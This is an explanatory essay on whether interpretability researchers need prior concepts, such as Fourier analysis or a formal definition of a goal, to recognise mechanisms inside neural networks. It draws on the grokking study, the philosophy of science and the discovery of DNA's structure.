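# Whether researchers must already have the right concepts to recognise a mechanism inside a neural network

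## What it means to recognise a mechanism inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training procedure rather than by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained network to learn how it computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training but in almost all cases do not understand what it has produced. Researchers have nevertheless worked out the mechanism for some small networks and for some parts of large ones, meaning the steps by which parts of the network together produce a behaviour.

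In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face. They found waves in the network's internal values and showed that it adds by rotating around a circle. Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, is an obvious tool for studying such patterns. Sharkey and colleagues remark that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect, but the people who found it already knew what a Fourier transform was. Researchers disagree about how much that prior knowledge mattered. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to find an AI system's goals in the same way, because it is unclear what mathematics, if any, would serve the same purpose there.

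### The parts of a network

Nanda and colleagues studied a network small enough to describe in full. It is a transformer, the design used in present-day language models, and it takes three symbols as input: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. Both numbers run from 0 to 112. The right answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, just as nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock.

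Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with every new pair *a*, *b*. The first set of weights is the embedding, which Neel Nanda, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), describes as a lookup table. It holds a list of 128 weights for each of the 113 possible numbers, and the list represents that number in the later steps. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and the network next uses four of them to move information about *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign. At that position, each of 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A last set of weights turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores, one per possible answer, and the network's answer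 is the one with the highest score.

With these sizes, the network has a little over 200,000 weights and 512 neuron activations for each of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A large language model has the same kinds of parts, but far more of them, arranged in many layers.

### Reverse engineering, with and without a guess

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which contains machine instructions but not the programmer's readable text. The network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, and its activations correspond to the contents of the computer's memory. Someone reverse engineering a program has no variable names to go by. They must decide how to divide the memory into variables, then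 work out what each one means from how the instructions use it.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypothesis. Even the first step is difficult, because many neurons, which seem the natural parts to choose, respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. There may be no single correct way to divide a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of biology and neuroscience to argue that a complex system has mechanisms at several levels, and that the level worth describing depends on what the investigator wants to explain or control.

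Researchers look for mechanisms in two ways. Hypothesis-driven work, which much of the literature calls top-down, begins with a guess about what is there. Suppose a network decides whether a list of ten numbers is a reordering of the numbers 1 to 10. It could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or it could look for a repeated number, since ten numbers drawn from that range with no repeats must include them all. A hypothesis-driven researcher writes down these candidates and checks which one matches the network's activations. Bottom-up work begins with the network's internals and no stated guess. The researcher isolates the parts that matter for a behaviour and only then tries to say what they do.

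The argument for working bottom-up is that researchers can easily confirm a wrong guess about a network. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. A researcher who suspects that a layer contains a dog-head detector trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a chosen quantity from the layer's activations. The probe can succeed even if the layer contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The network may not combine them into a dog-head detector until the next layer.

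In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) observe that in bottom-up work, a computer can do much of the search for relevant parts, but interpreting those parts takes a great deal of human effort. For a task as broad as predicting the next word, the search may return the whole network. They also object that hypothesis-driven work has no systematic way to produce candidate hypotheses, and that for complex tasks it is often unclear what a plausible one would look like.

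A researcher who plots some of a network's weights with no idea what will appear still brings a vocabulary, the concepts available for describing what turns up, which may include a great deal of mathematics. So a discovery's origin in bottom-up work does not establish whether the discoverer needed the right concept beforehand.

### The same numbers in two bases

Consider this list of eight numbers:

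1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71

The sequence is a single wave, cos(2π·3*t*/8), sampled at the whole numbers *t* = 0 to 7 and rounded to two decimals. It looks irregular because the wave completes three cycles in eight steps, which is too fast for the eye to follow from so few points.

A basis is a set of elementary patterns from which one can build any list of a given length. The ordinary basis for lists of eight consists of eight patterns, each with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, and writing out the list as above amounts to saying how much of each pattern it contains. The Fourier basis also has eight patterns, but they are waves: cosines that complete 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cycles over the length of the list, and sines that complete 1, 2 and 3. The discrete Fourier transform converts from the ordinary basis to the wave description. For a list of *N* numbers *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on,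 the amount of frequency *k* is

$$X_k = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} x_t \, e^{-2\pi i k t/N}$$

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, since e^(−iθ) = cos θ − *i* sin θ. So one multiplies each entry in the list by the matching value of a cosine of frequency *k* and adds up the products, then does the same with a sine. A large total means the list contains a lot of that wave. For the eight numbers above, the cosines of frequency 3 and frequency 1 give the following.

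| *t* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | |
| List × cosine of frequency 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| List × cosine of frequency 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The remaining cosines and all the sines in the basis also give 0. (The formula also gives values for frequencies 5, 6 and 7, but on eight points these only mirror the values for 3, 2 and 1.) A list is sparse in a basis if only a few non-zero numbers describe it there. This list has six non-zero entries in the ordinary basis and one in the Fourier basis, so it is sparse only in the Fourier basis. The list 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 is sparse only in the ordinary basis, because it has one non-zero entry there and its Fourier transform has the same size at every frequency.

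The same transform can be applied to the adding network's embedding, because each of its 128 columns is a list of 113 numbers. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) stress in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work, that the transform is just a change of basis and adds nothing to the weights. They also explain that sparsity counts as evidence because, if the network's computation did not use waves, its weights should contain roughly equal amounts of every frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable size.

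A researcher has to pick a basis before computing anything in it, and there are infinitely many. The choice can hide a structure or reveal it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), for example, describes a network trained to multiply whose embedding looks dense under the Fourier transform suited to addition but sparse under one suited to multiplication.

### Noticing, recognising and testing

"Finding a mechanism" covers three achievements that depend on prior concepts to different degrees. Noticing is seeing that there is structure, recognising is saying what the structure is, and testing is intervening on the network to check whether it uses that structure.

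A reader who knows no trigonometry can still see that the last four of the eight numbers given earlier are the first four with their signs reversed, and that only five different values occur. That reader has noticed a real pattern without being able to identify it as a cosine of frequency 3. Recognising a mechanism in a network takes more than naming the curve, because the researcher also has to explain how the waves help compute the sum of *a* and *b*.

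Researchers can detect a shared mechanism before anyone has said what it is. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for the reordering task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. They then compared the networks' activations with a procedure that uses no description of any algorithm. On their measure of agreement, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average and 0.01 with the counting ones. Sun and Toneva had built the networks themselves, so this was a check on the procedure and not a discovery. Neuroscience has a similar case. According to Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, researchers had long known where in the brain the circuits for speech lie, but came to understand the parts better only after theorists had proposed the computational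 steps that speech processing requires.

It is easy to think one has recognised a mechanism without testing it, as the dog's head shows. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which language networks carried linguistic information that their task did not require. The presence of information in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Researchers usually test for use by ablation, which means deleting part of the computation and seeing how the output changes. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, class the waves as suggestive evidence and use ablations to confirm their account.

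Ablation also has limits. Hu and colleagues point out that when a researcher removes an attention head, later parts of the network may partly compensate, and that a drop in performance shows that a part matters but not what it does. They recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then deriving from it which quantities should change under an intervention and which should not. Such a test needs a fairly exact hypothesis, so researchers need a vocabulary exact enough to state one.

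Recognising a mechanism means saying what it is, so it requires a vocabulary by definition. The open question is when the researcher has to acquire that vocabulary. A researcher who notices an odd repeating pattern might consult a textbook or ask a mathematician, and recognise it as waves a week later. But the researcher might also never notice the pattern, because it isn't visible in the basis they happened to examine.

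### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that researchers must already have the right concepts can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always say which one they mean.

The mildest reading is that an observer always needs some concepts, which is close to trivial. Vilas and colleagues note that even bottom-up researchers choose which components to examine and at what level of detail, which disturbances to apply, and which behaviours to study, and that a human then interprets the results. Hu and colleagues add that no measurement is neutral, because what a researcher observes depends partly on the operations used to observe it. Olah describes bottom-up work as proceeding without a theory in advance. This is consistent with the mildest reading, because he starts with the concepts of a neuron, a variable and a detector, but no theory of what the particular network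 contains.

A stronger claim is that the researcher needs the specific mathematical concept in advance. On this view, a researcher who does not know Fourier analysis would not discover the waves, or would at best look at a plot of them and forget it. The claim would be false if people regularly notice a pattern first and find or invent the mathematics afterwards. It is supported by cases in which competent people looked at a structure in the wrong terms and missed it. It may also hold for some mechanisms and not others, depending on how visible the pattern is to someone who cannot name it.

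A still stronger claim is that the researcher needs a full formal theory in advance, with exact definitions of the kind of thing sought and results about when it will appear. Knowing Fourier analysis would not meet this requirement, because it is a theory of waves, not of which algorithms a network will learn. The field has done a good deal of work on loosely defined objects. Olah concedes that it is surprisingly hard to give a satisfying definition of a "feature", the basic unit that he and many others look for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that careful empirical reverse engineering has already uncovered many mechanisms, and that theory should make the field's core assumptions precise and explain how mechanisms form during training. Defenders of the demand for a formal theory can reply that the successes so far involve unusually easy objects, and that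 goals are harder to recognise.

Hardly anyone disputes that an observer needs some concepts. People disagree about the other two claims, and a person can accept one and reject the other. For example, a researcher may need to know about waves already to make sense of a periodic embedding, but not need a theory of how networks learn to add.

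## The view that the concept must come first

The case for needing the right concept in advance runs roughly as follows.

1. The same activations have endlessly many correct descriptions.
2. A description explains a network only if it is short enough for a person to grasp.
3. Which descriptions are short depends on the concepts the observer already has.
4. So a mechanism looks like noise to an observer who lacks the concept for it.
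5. Nobody yet has a formal concept of a goal.
6. So the goals of an AI system will look like noise until somebody works one out.

This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author states all six steps. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen comes closest, with a parable about a computer whose memory makes no sense to anyone who lacks the right idea. John Wentworth argues that badly chosen concepts make a simple system look complicated, and separately that inspecting a network for goals requires a mathematical account of what a goal is. Both work on agent foundations, which seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and abstraction. Other writers state individual premises, usually while arguing for something else.

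### Why a missing concept could look like noise

A network can be described accurately in any basis and any units, so researchers need a criterion other than accuracy to identify the descriptions that explain it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that researchers already have a complete and exact account of what a network does in the full list of its arithmetic. Nobody regards that list as understanding. The demand for a shorter account has critics. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and doubts that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph. If someone could, it adds, the model itself could probably be far smaller. This objection applies to short descriptions of a whole model, and leaves open whether particular mechanisms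 inside the model have short descriptions.

The claim that brevity depends on the observer has an exact form in the theory of computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of data *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. The conditional version, *K*(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that does this when given *y* as input, so the program itself need not contain *y*. In interpretability, *x* can be a network's weights or activations, and *y* the concepts a researcher already has.

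The embedding of the adding network shows how large the difference can be. It has 128 columns of 113 numbers, so listing them all at eight bits each takes 115,712 bits. A researcher who knows about waves can name the six frequencies that matter and give a size and an offset for each one in each column. That takes 128 × 6 × 2 × 8 = 12,288 bits, plus a few dozen to name the frequencies, ignoring the small remainder that the waves leave out.

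The same theory also limits the premise, however. Finzi and colleagues recall that translating from one programming language to another changes the complexity of any data by at most a constant:

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

The constant depends on the two languages and not on *x*, because a programmer can write a translator once and reuse it. Similarly, an observer who lacks a concept can define it once and reuse the definition. Suppose defining a cosine from scratch takes 1,000 bits. For a single column, which takes 904 bits as a raw list, the definition adds more bits than it saves. For all 128 columns, the total with the definition is about 13,300 bits, less than an eighth of the raw list. Given enough data, the shortest description will include the definition of a cosine even if the observer started without the concept.

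But somebody has to find that description, and no general procedure can do so. Finzi and colleagues stress how much this matters for observers with limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence. If such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, an observer without the seed has no feasible way to distinguish the sequence from coin flips, even though it has a very short description. A missing concept may therefore be a small obstacle or an insurmountable one, depending on how hard it is to get from the data to the concept, which *K* does not measure.

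"Noise" is also too strong a word for what a researcher sees in a working network. The network gets its sums right and fails when some of its parts are deleted, so it must have structure even if every plot looks like static. The multiplying network's embedding, for example, can look like static under the wrong transform. A more careful version of the fourth step would say that the mechanism looks complex and patternless, and that the researcher may wrongly conclude there is no simpler account.

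### Meno, theory-laden observation and Marr

An early version of the puzzle about recognising something unfamiliar appears in Plato's *Meno* (quoted here from Lamb's 1924 translation). Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing whose nature they do not know at all. Even if the searcher stumbles on it, he asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates this as a dilemma: a person has no need to inquire into what they know, and cannot inquire into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

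The dilemma leaves out partial knowledge. A doctor investigating a new disease does not know its cause, but knows that the cause should be present in the sick and that removing it should help. Similarly, people who study a network that adds numbers know that whatever mechanism they find must produce correct sums. That is enough to check a proposed mechanism, but it gives little help in thinking of one.

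Philosophers of science later argued that prior beliefs affect observation itself. Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), asked whether Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler would see the same thing at dawn. Hanson argued that Brahe, who believed that the sun moves around the earth, would see the sun climb, while Kepler would see the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Philosophers call observation of this kind theory-laden.

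Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used the discovery of Uranus as an example. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. William Herschel, who had a better telescope, then noticed that the object had a visible disc, which a star would not. He announced that it was a comet, and other astronomers concluded that it was a planet only some months later. The seventeen earlier sightings are good evidence that people overlook what they do not expect. Herschel, however, noticed something odd while he still had the wrong category for the object. Everyone involved already had the concept of a planet but had not considered that it might apply.

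The neuroscientist David Marr made a more specific demand. He distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to AI. For a cash register, the computational level is what it does, which is add. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level is the gears or circuits that perform those steps. Marr thought that to understand how birds fly, one should begin with aerodynamics and not with what feathers are made of. By the same reasoning, someone with no concept of addition would struggle to see why a register's wheels turn as they do.

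Marr's advice supports a narrower claim than the one in the six steps. He advised having a theory of the task, and everyone who studied the adding network knew its task because the researchers had chosen it. Knowing that a network adds is not enough to know that it uses waves to do so. Influence also runs in the other direction, according to He and colleagues, since knowledge of the physical parts restricts which algorithms are possible. They observe that most interpretability work has concentrated on implementation and that the computational level remains relatively unexplored. Their own example, deception by AI systems, is harder than addition because researchers have not settled what would formally count as lying.

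The mathematician Richard Hamming argued in a 1980 essay on why mathematics works so well in science that people see what they look for, much as a person in blue-tinted glasses sees a bluish world. He repeated the astronomer Arthur Eddington's parable about men who fished with a net, examined their catch and concluded that the sea's fish have a minimum size. On this view, a researcher who applies Fourier analysis to everything will describe everything in terms of waves.

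One of Hamming's examples suggests a reply. While writing a book on digital filters, he wondered why everyone in the field used Fourier methods, and found a reason in the problem. Engineers want a filter to behave the same today as tomorrow, and the waves *e*^(*iωt*) are the functions that a shift in time only multiplies by a constant. The adding network's task is similar, because adding 1 to a number on the 113-hour clock is a shift that multiplies a wave of frequency *k* by the fixed factor *e*^(2π*ik*/113). Waves therefore suit the task, and a sufficiently good mathematician might have derived them from it. Hamming also observed that people invented vectors after single numbers had proved inadequate for describing forces, so the concept came after the failure.

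### Crick and the helix

The discovery of DNA's structure is perhaps the best historical case for having the mathematics ready. In the early 1950s, crystallographers photographed the pattern that X-rays make after passing through a sample. This pattern is closely related to the Fourier transform of the arrangement of atoms, so it does not look like the molecule that produced it. In 1952 William Cochran, Francis Crick and Vladimir Vand published the pattern that a helix should produce.

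According to the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research's *Introduction to Fiber Diffraction*, the scattered rays from a helix fall on a series of evenly spaced lines at right angles to its axis. Along each line, the strength of the scattering follows Bessel functions, which take the place of the sines and cosines used for ordinary crystals. In the simplest case, a smooth helix of radius *r*, the amplitude on line *n* at a distance *R* from the centre is proportional to

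$$J_n(2\pi R r)$$

where *J*ₙ is the Bessel function of order *n*. Each of these functions has a strong first peak followed by weaker ripples, and the peak moves outwards as *n* increases. For orders 1 to 5 it comes when the quantity in brackets is about 1.8, 3.1, 4.2, 5.3 and 6.4. The steps are nearly equal, so the strongest spots on successive lines lie along a nearly straight diagonal. The pattern is symmetrical above and below the centre and to left and right, which gives four diagonals that meet in the middle. A helix therefore produces an X.

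The theory also covers helices made of separate units. The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) explains that spots can appear on the central axis only on lines whose number is a multiple of the number of units in each repeat. In B-DNA, the wetter form of DNA, the first strong spot on the axis away from the centre falls on the tenth line. Someone who knows the rule can read off ten units per turn by eye from what would otherwise look like a smudge at the edge of the photograph.

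Crick did not develop the theory for DNA. According to the US National Library of Medicine, he and Cochran used it to support a proposal that many polypeptides, the chains that make up proteins, are helices. So he was already an expert in helical diffraction when his supervisor, Max Perutz, showed him a report on the DNA work at King's College London, as Harvard's *The Eagle Pub* recounts. Schindler (2007), in *Model, Theory, and Evidence in the Discovery of the DNA Structure*, calls the theory "absolutely crucial" to Crick and James Watson's discovery. Schindler contrasts their top-down approach with the bottom-up one of Rosalind Franklin, who took the best X-ray photographs at King's, and argues that hers ran into difficulties that only strong confidence in a model could overcome.

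Franklin, like Crick, had the concept of a helix, but she set it aside because the photographs of DNA's drier A form seemed to be evidence against it. In a chapter of *Wilkens Diffraction* on the work of Franklin and her colleague Maurice Wilkins, Qiao (2025) quotes a statement that the results "suggest a helical structure" with two, three or four chains. King's College London records that a research student there built a helical model in late 1951, and that Franklin considered modelling premature. In May 1952 she took a photograph of the B form that showed a clear X. Yet that year she also circulated a mock obituary for the helix, and Johnson, in *On DNA's Anniversary*, describes her as led astray by her own evidence.

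Watson and Crick first proposed a three-stranded structure, and Franklin pointed out in 1951 that it could not be right. Her measurements later helped them find the correct structure. The National Library of Medicine lists her determination of the crystal's symmetry as a final, critical piece of evidence that Crick noted.

So the helix case supports the claim that a researcher may need to know how to use a specific mathematical concept to interpret a pattern quickly. It doesn't show that the researcher needs a theory of the object being studied. The formula applies to any helix, and Crick brought it from proteins to DNA much as someone might bring Fourier analysis from radio engineering to a neural network.

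### True Names and the choice of ontology

Agent foundations researchers want more than borrowed mathematics. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) uses "True Name" for a mathematical definition of a concept that still works when someone tries hard to exploit its flaws. His example is an electronic device that must not leak its internal signals by radio. An engineer might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the internal ones, but an adversary could still recover information from subtler statistical patterns.

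A small case shows how. Suppose an internal signal *X* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the device broadcasts its square, *Y* = *X*². The correlation is exactly zero, because the averages of *X* and of *XY* are both zero. Yet anyone who receives *Y* = 0 knows that *X* is 0. The better definition of a leak is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

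This is about 0.92 bits for the leak just described. It is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent, in which case no method can recover anything about *X* from *Y*.

Wentworth applies the idea to AI systems that learn goals other than the ones their developers intended. With True Names for "optimizer" and "goal", he writes, people could inspect a trained system directly and see whether it contained such a goal. He concedes that people sometimes succeed without a formal definition. Markets produced good nails, and one-time pads (a method of encryption) kept messages secret, long before anyone had the relevant mathematics. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and that with a powerful AI system they might not discover the mistake until it was too late.

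His other argument is closer to the claim about noise. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth argues that "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a way of dividing a system into parts. Researchers treated neurons, directions in activation space or simple components of weight matrices as the natural units of a network, then found that each unit responds to several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because they picked the units for convenience. He imagines a modeller who tries to represent a neural network as a decision tree, needs an absurdly large tree, and concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated.

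A decision tree shows how long a description can become without the right concepts. Suppose a system reports whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. A decision tree that checks one digit at a time needs 1,024 endpoints to describe this system, because changing any digit changes the answer. Someone who has the concept of an odd number can describe it in one sentence.

A description may be huge because researchers chose the wrong vocabulary or because no short description exists. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's later account of the same programme, asks why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C. A computer simulation of the molecules gives the right figure, but the commenter thinks that no explanation a person could follow would show why it is one temperature and not the other. Another reader replies that simple rules might get fairly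 close. Wentworth's general optimism rests partly on biology. He once expected evolved systems to be unintelligible, but changed his mind after reading about the regular patterns in networks of genes. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about any particular mechanism. A researcher who fails to find a short description cannot tell from the failure alone whether one exists.

Wentworth's 2023 plan says that discovering a domain's natural divisions takes "effort and looking-at-the-system". The 2025 update describes two ways to do this. One starts from the physical world. In a box of gas, for example, collisions magnify any small uncertainty about the molecules until almost all information about their starting positions is useless. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, still help to predict what the gas will do, so any observer, human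 or not, has reason to think in terms of them.

The other side of the programme starts from trained networks. A researcher would train several networks of different designs on real-world data and see which ways of representing the world recur inside them. Wentworth hopes to learn how networks store the structure of their surroundings without knowing that structure beforehand. If this worked, researchers would need a theory of storage first, but they could learn the particular concepts by looking. He describes this side of the programme as wide open, and so far it has no result that would show whether this order is right.

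### The alien computer

In Benson-Tilsen's 2024 parable, an explorer in the ruins of an alien civilisation finds a working computer. The explorer can watch the contents of its memory change but does not know what program is running. Benson-Tilsen supposes, for example, that the program uses a hash table and that the explorer has never heard of one. A hash table stores items so that a program can find them again quickly. The program applies a scrambling rule to each item's name and uses the result to decide where in memory the item goes.

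Watching the computer's memory doesn't help much. The table occupies different regions of memory at different times. Two names sometimes scramble to the same place, and where this happens depends on the data. In some programming languages the scrambling rule changes from one run to the next, so even the same data produce a different pattern. Benson-Tilsen thinks an expert on hash tables might sometimes work out what the computer is doing, but a person without the concept would not know what to look for.

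The proposed remedy is to leave the alien computer alone for a while and try to write useful programs. A programmer who often has to check whether an item has come up before will have a reason to invent something like a hash table, and can then recognise one in the alien computer. By analogy, Benson-Tilsen advises people who want to understand minds to examine and experiment with their own thinking instead of reading the structure of thought off neurons. The concept still comes before the recognition, but it comes from practical work on the same kind of problem and doesn't require a finished formal theory.

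A hash table is an unusually hard case. Its scrambling rule is designed to spread items evenly, so the memory looks a little like the output of a pseudorandom generator. Training puts no comparable pressure on a network to scramble its activations, or to keep them readable. Interpretability researchers also have the network's weights, which correspond to the program, and can run the network on any input. In another version of the parable, Benson-Tilsen lets the observer see all of the memory and the processor, and still expects great difficulty. But the parable's conclusion is about speed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that ordinary investigation would succeed in the very long run, and that a person who studied a calculator closely and asked the right questions would eventually arrive at addition.

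### From some concept to a finished one

The premises about short descriptions do not show that a person needs the concept before looking, or that the concept must be formal. The second requirement appears without any defence in the fifth step, where "the concept" from the fourth step becomes "a formal concept". Informal concepts shorten descriptions too. Kuhn's astronomers had no formal definition of a planet, but the word still let them describe a set of puzzling positions as an orbit.

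Wentworth's argument about True Names could fill the gap, but only for some purposes. An engineer who finds that a radio signal correlates with a secret one has found a leak, even without knowing about mutual information. The engineer needs mutual information, the better definition, to certify that there is no leak. If goals are similar, researchers might recognise some inside a network with a rough notion of what a goal is, and need an exact definition only to rule out others. Ruling out others may well matter most for safety. That is a strong reason to want a formal theory, but it differs from the claim that goals will be invisible without one.

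Hewitt and colleagues accept that people lack words for many of the concepts that machines use, but they propose coining a word first and learning what it means afterwards. In one demonstration, they trained a new word to stand for a language model's own notion of a good response, then used it in prompts to see what the model would produce. They also cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters did not have these concepts beforehand, but they knew a great many related ones, and Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that people can learn a new concept only if it is close enough to what they already understand. Being able to use a concept in play also does not mean being able to explain how the network computes it.

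A different objection in the comments on the 2025 update is that Wentworth is looking for the finished concept too early. One commenter compares his method to that of Aristotle's followers, whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to a general principle. The commenter thinks Wentworth's theory of "natural latents" lumps together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the general concept of a tree. Natural latents are roughly pieces of information that many parts of a system carry redundantly and that account for the connections between those parts, as the energy of a gas does. The commenter recommends studying many particular words closely and generalising slowly. Another commenter says that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, because many separate ideas go into each.

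The Baconian commenter admits to not having followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024. The commenter criticises how Wentworth looks for the right ontology, but elsewhere in the discussion praises his insistence on finding it. Wentworth can reply that a few quantities do summarise a gas, and that physicists were right to look for them. But a gas is exceptionally uniform, so success there is weak evidence that one definition will fit all concepts, or all goals. If goals are of several different kinds, a definition drawn from a few tidy examples would fit only some of them, and researchers would need to examine many actual cases before they could write a better one.

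## The view that careful looking can come first

Many interpretability researchers prefer to examine a large number of real cases before settling their definitions. They think ordinary concepts and general-purpose tools are enough to start with, and that they can develop specialised ones from what they find.

### Neural networks as objects of natural science

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defended this approach after spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They thought interpretability resembled the immature sciences Kuhn described, whose members disagree about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge a result. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, and others wanted trials with users. Olah and colleagues suggested borrowing a standard from natural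 science instead, by treating a network as a biologist treats an organism and making claims about it that an experiment could prove false.

Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, so the researchers concentrated on circuits. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights that connect them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited, and for the smallest circuits this can be calculated. Olah later described this small-scale work as a foundation for more abstract accounts. Similarly, programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but they can go back to them to check a claim.

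One of the first subjects was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated these neurons, collected photographs that did the same, and drew artificial curves to see which ones activated them. When they rotated a picture, one neuron's response gradually faded and the next neuron in the family responded instead. They also read the weights and found strong positive connections, arranged in the shape of a curve, linking each neuron to simpler detectors for short stretches of the same curve. Finally, they set all the weights by hand to match this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

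Everyone knows what a curve is, so this case is little evidence about what happens when researchers lack a concept. A second family of neurons is more informative. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the image and smooth, blurry texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated these "high-low frequency detectors" and were at first confused by them. They later concluded that the neurons help to find the edges of objects, especially where the background is out of focus, and they found similar neurons in several other vision networks. Neel Nanda likewise reports that he had not predicted the algorithm he found in the adding network.

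These researchers noticed an unexpected feature before they recognised what it was, but they described it by combining terms they already had, including the old idea of "frequency". The case is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that a researcher must expect the particular feature than against the claim that the researcher must have the mathematics. Vision also suits this kind of work because few other mechanisms produce anything so easy to look at. A person who has never heard of spatial frequency can see that a picture is sharp on the left and blurred on the right.

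Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also compare the field to natural science, although they call it a strange one. Its objects are artificial and mathematical, and researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. Yet they argue that the data cannot be interpreted without human theory, which enters at every stage, from the choice of problem to the meaning a researcher assigns to a result.

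The history of *Zoom In* supports them, but it also suggests that people who hold a wrong theory can still notice evidence against it. Olah and colleagues started with the theoretical assumption that each neuron stands for one thing. That assumption was good enough for them to find exceptions to it by looking closely. One neuron, for example, responds to both cats and cars. They also found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal is spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

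### Dufay's two electricities

The historian Friedrich Steinle, in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), gives a general account of how concepts can emerge from experiments. He points out that the traditional view, in which a scientist thinks of a hypothesis and tests it with an experiment, requires a reliable language for stating the hypothesis. When that language fails, experimenters turn to what he calls exploratory experimentation. They vary one condition after another to find out which matter, and they revise their categories until the results follow a rule.

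The chemist Charles Dufay did this in Paris in the 1730s. People knew that a rubbed glass tube attracts small objects, and they thought of electricity as a single thing. Some had reported that electrified objects could also repel, but others explained this as attraction by something else nearby. Dufay showed that repulsion was real and that it could keep a scrap of gold leaf floating above an electrified tube. He then varied the objects' size and material, the distance between them and the way he electrified them, to find out when they attract and when they repel. For a long time he found only the narrow rule that an electrified object attracts a neutral one, electrifies it and then repels it.

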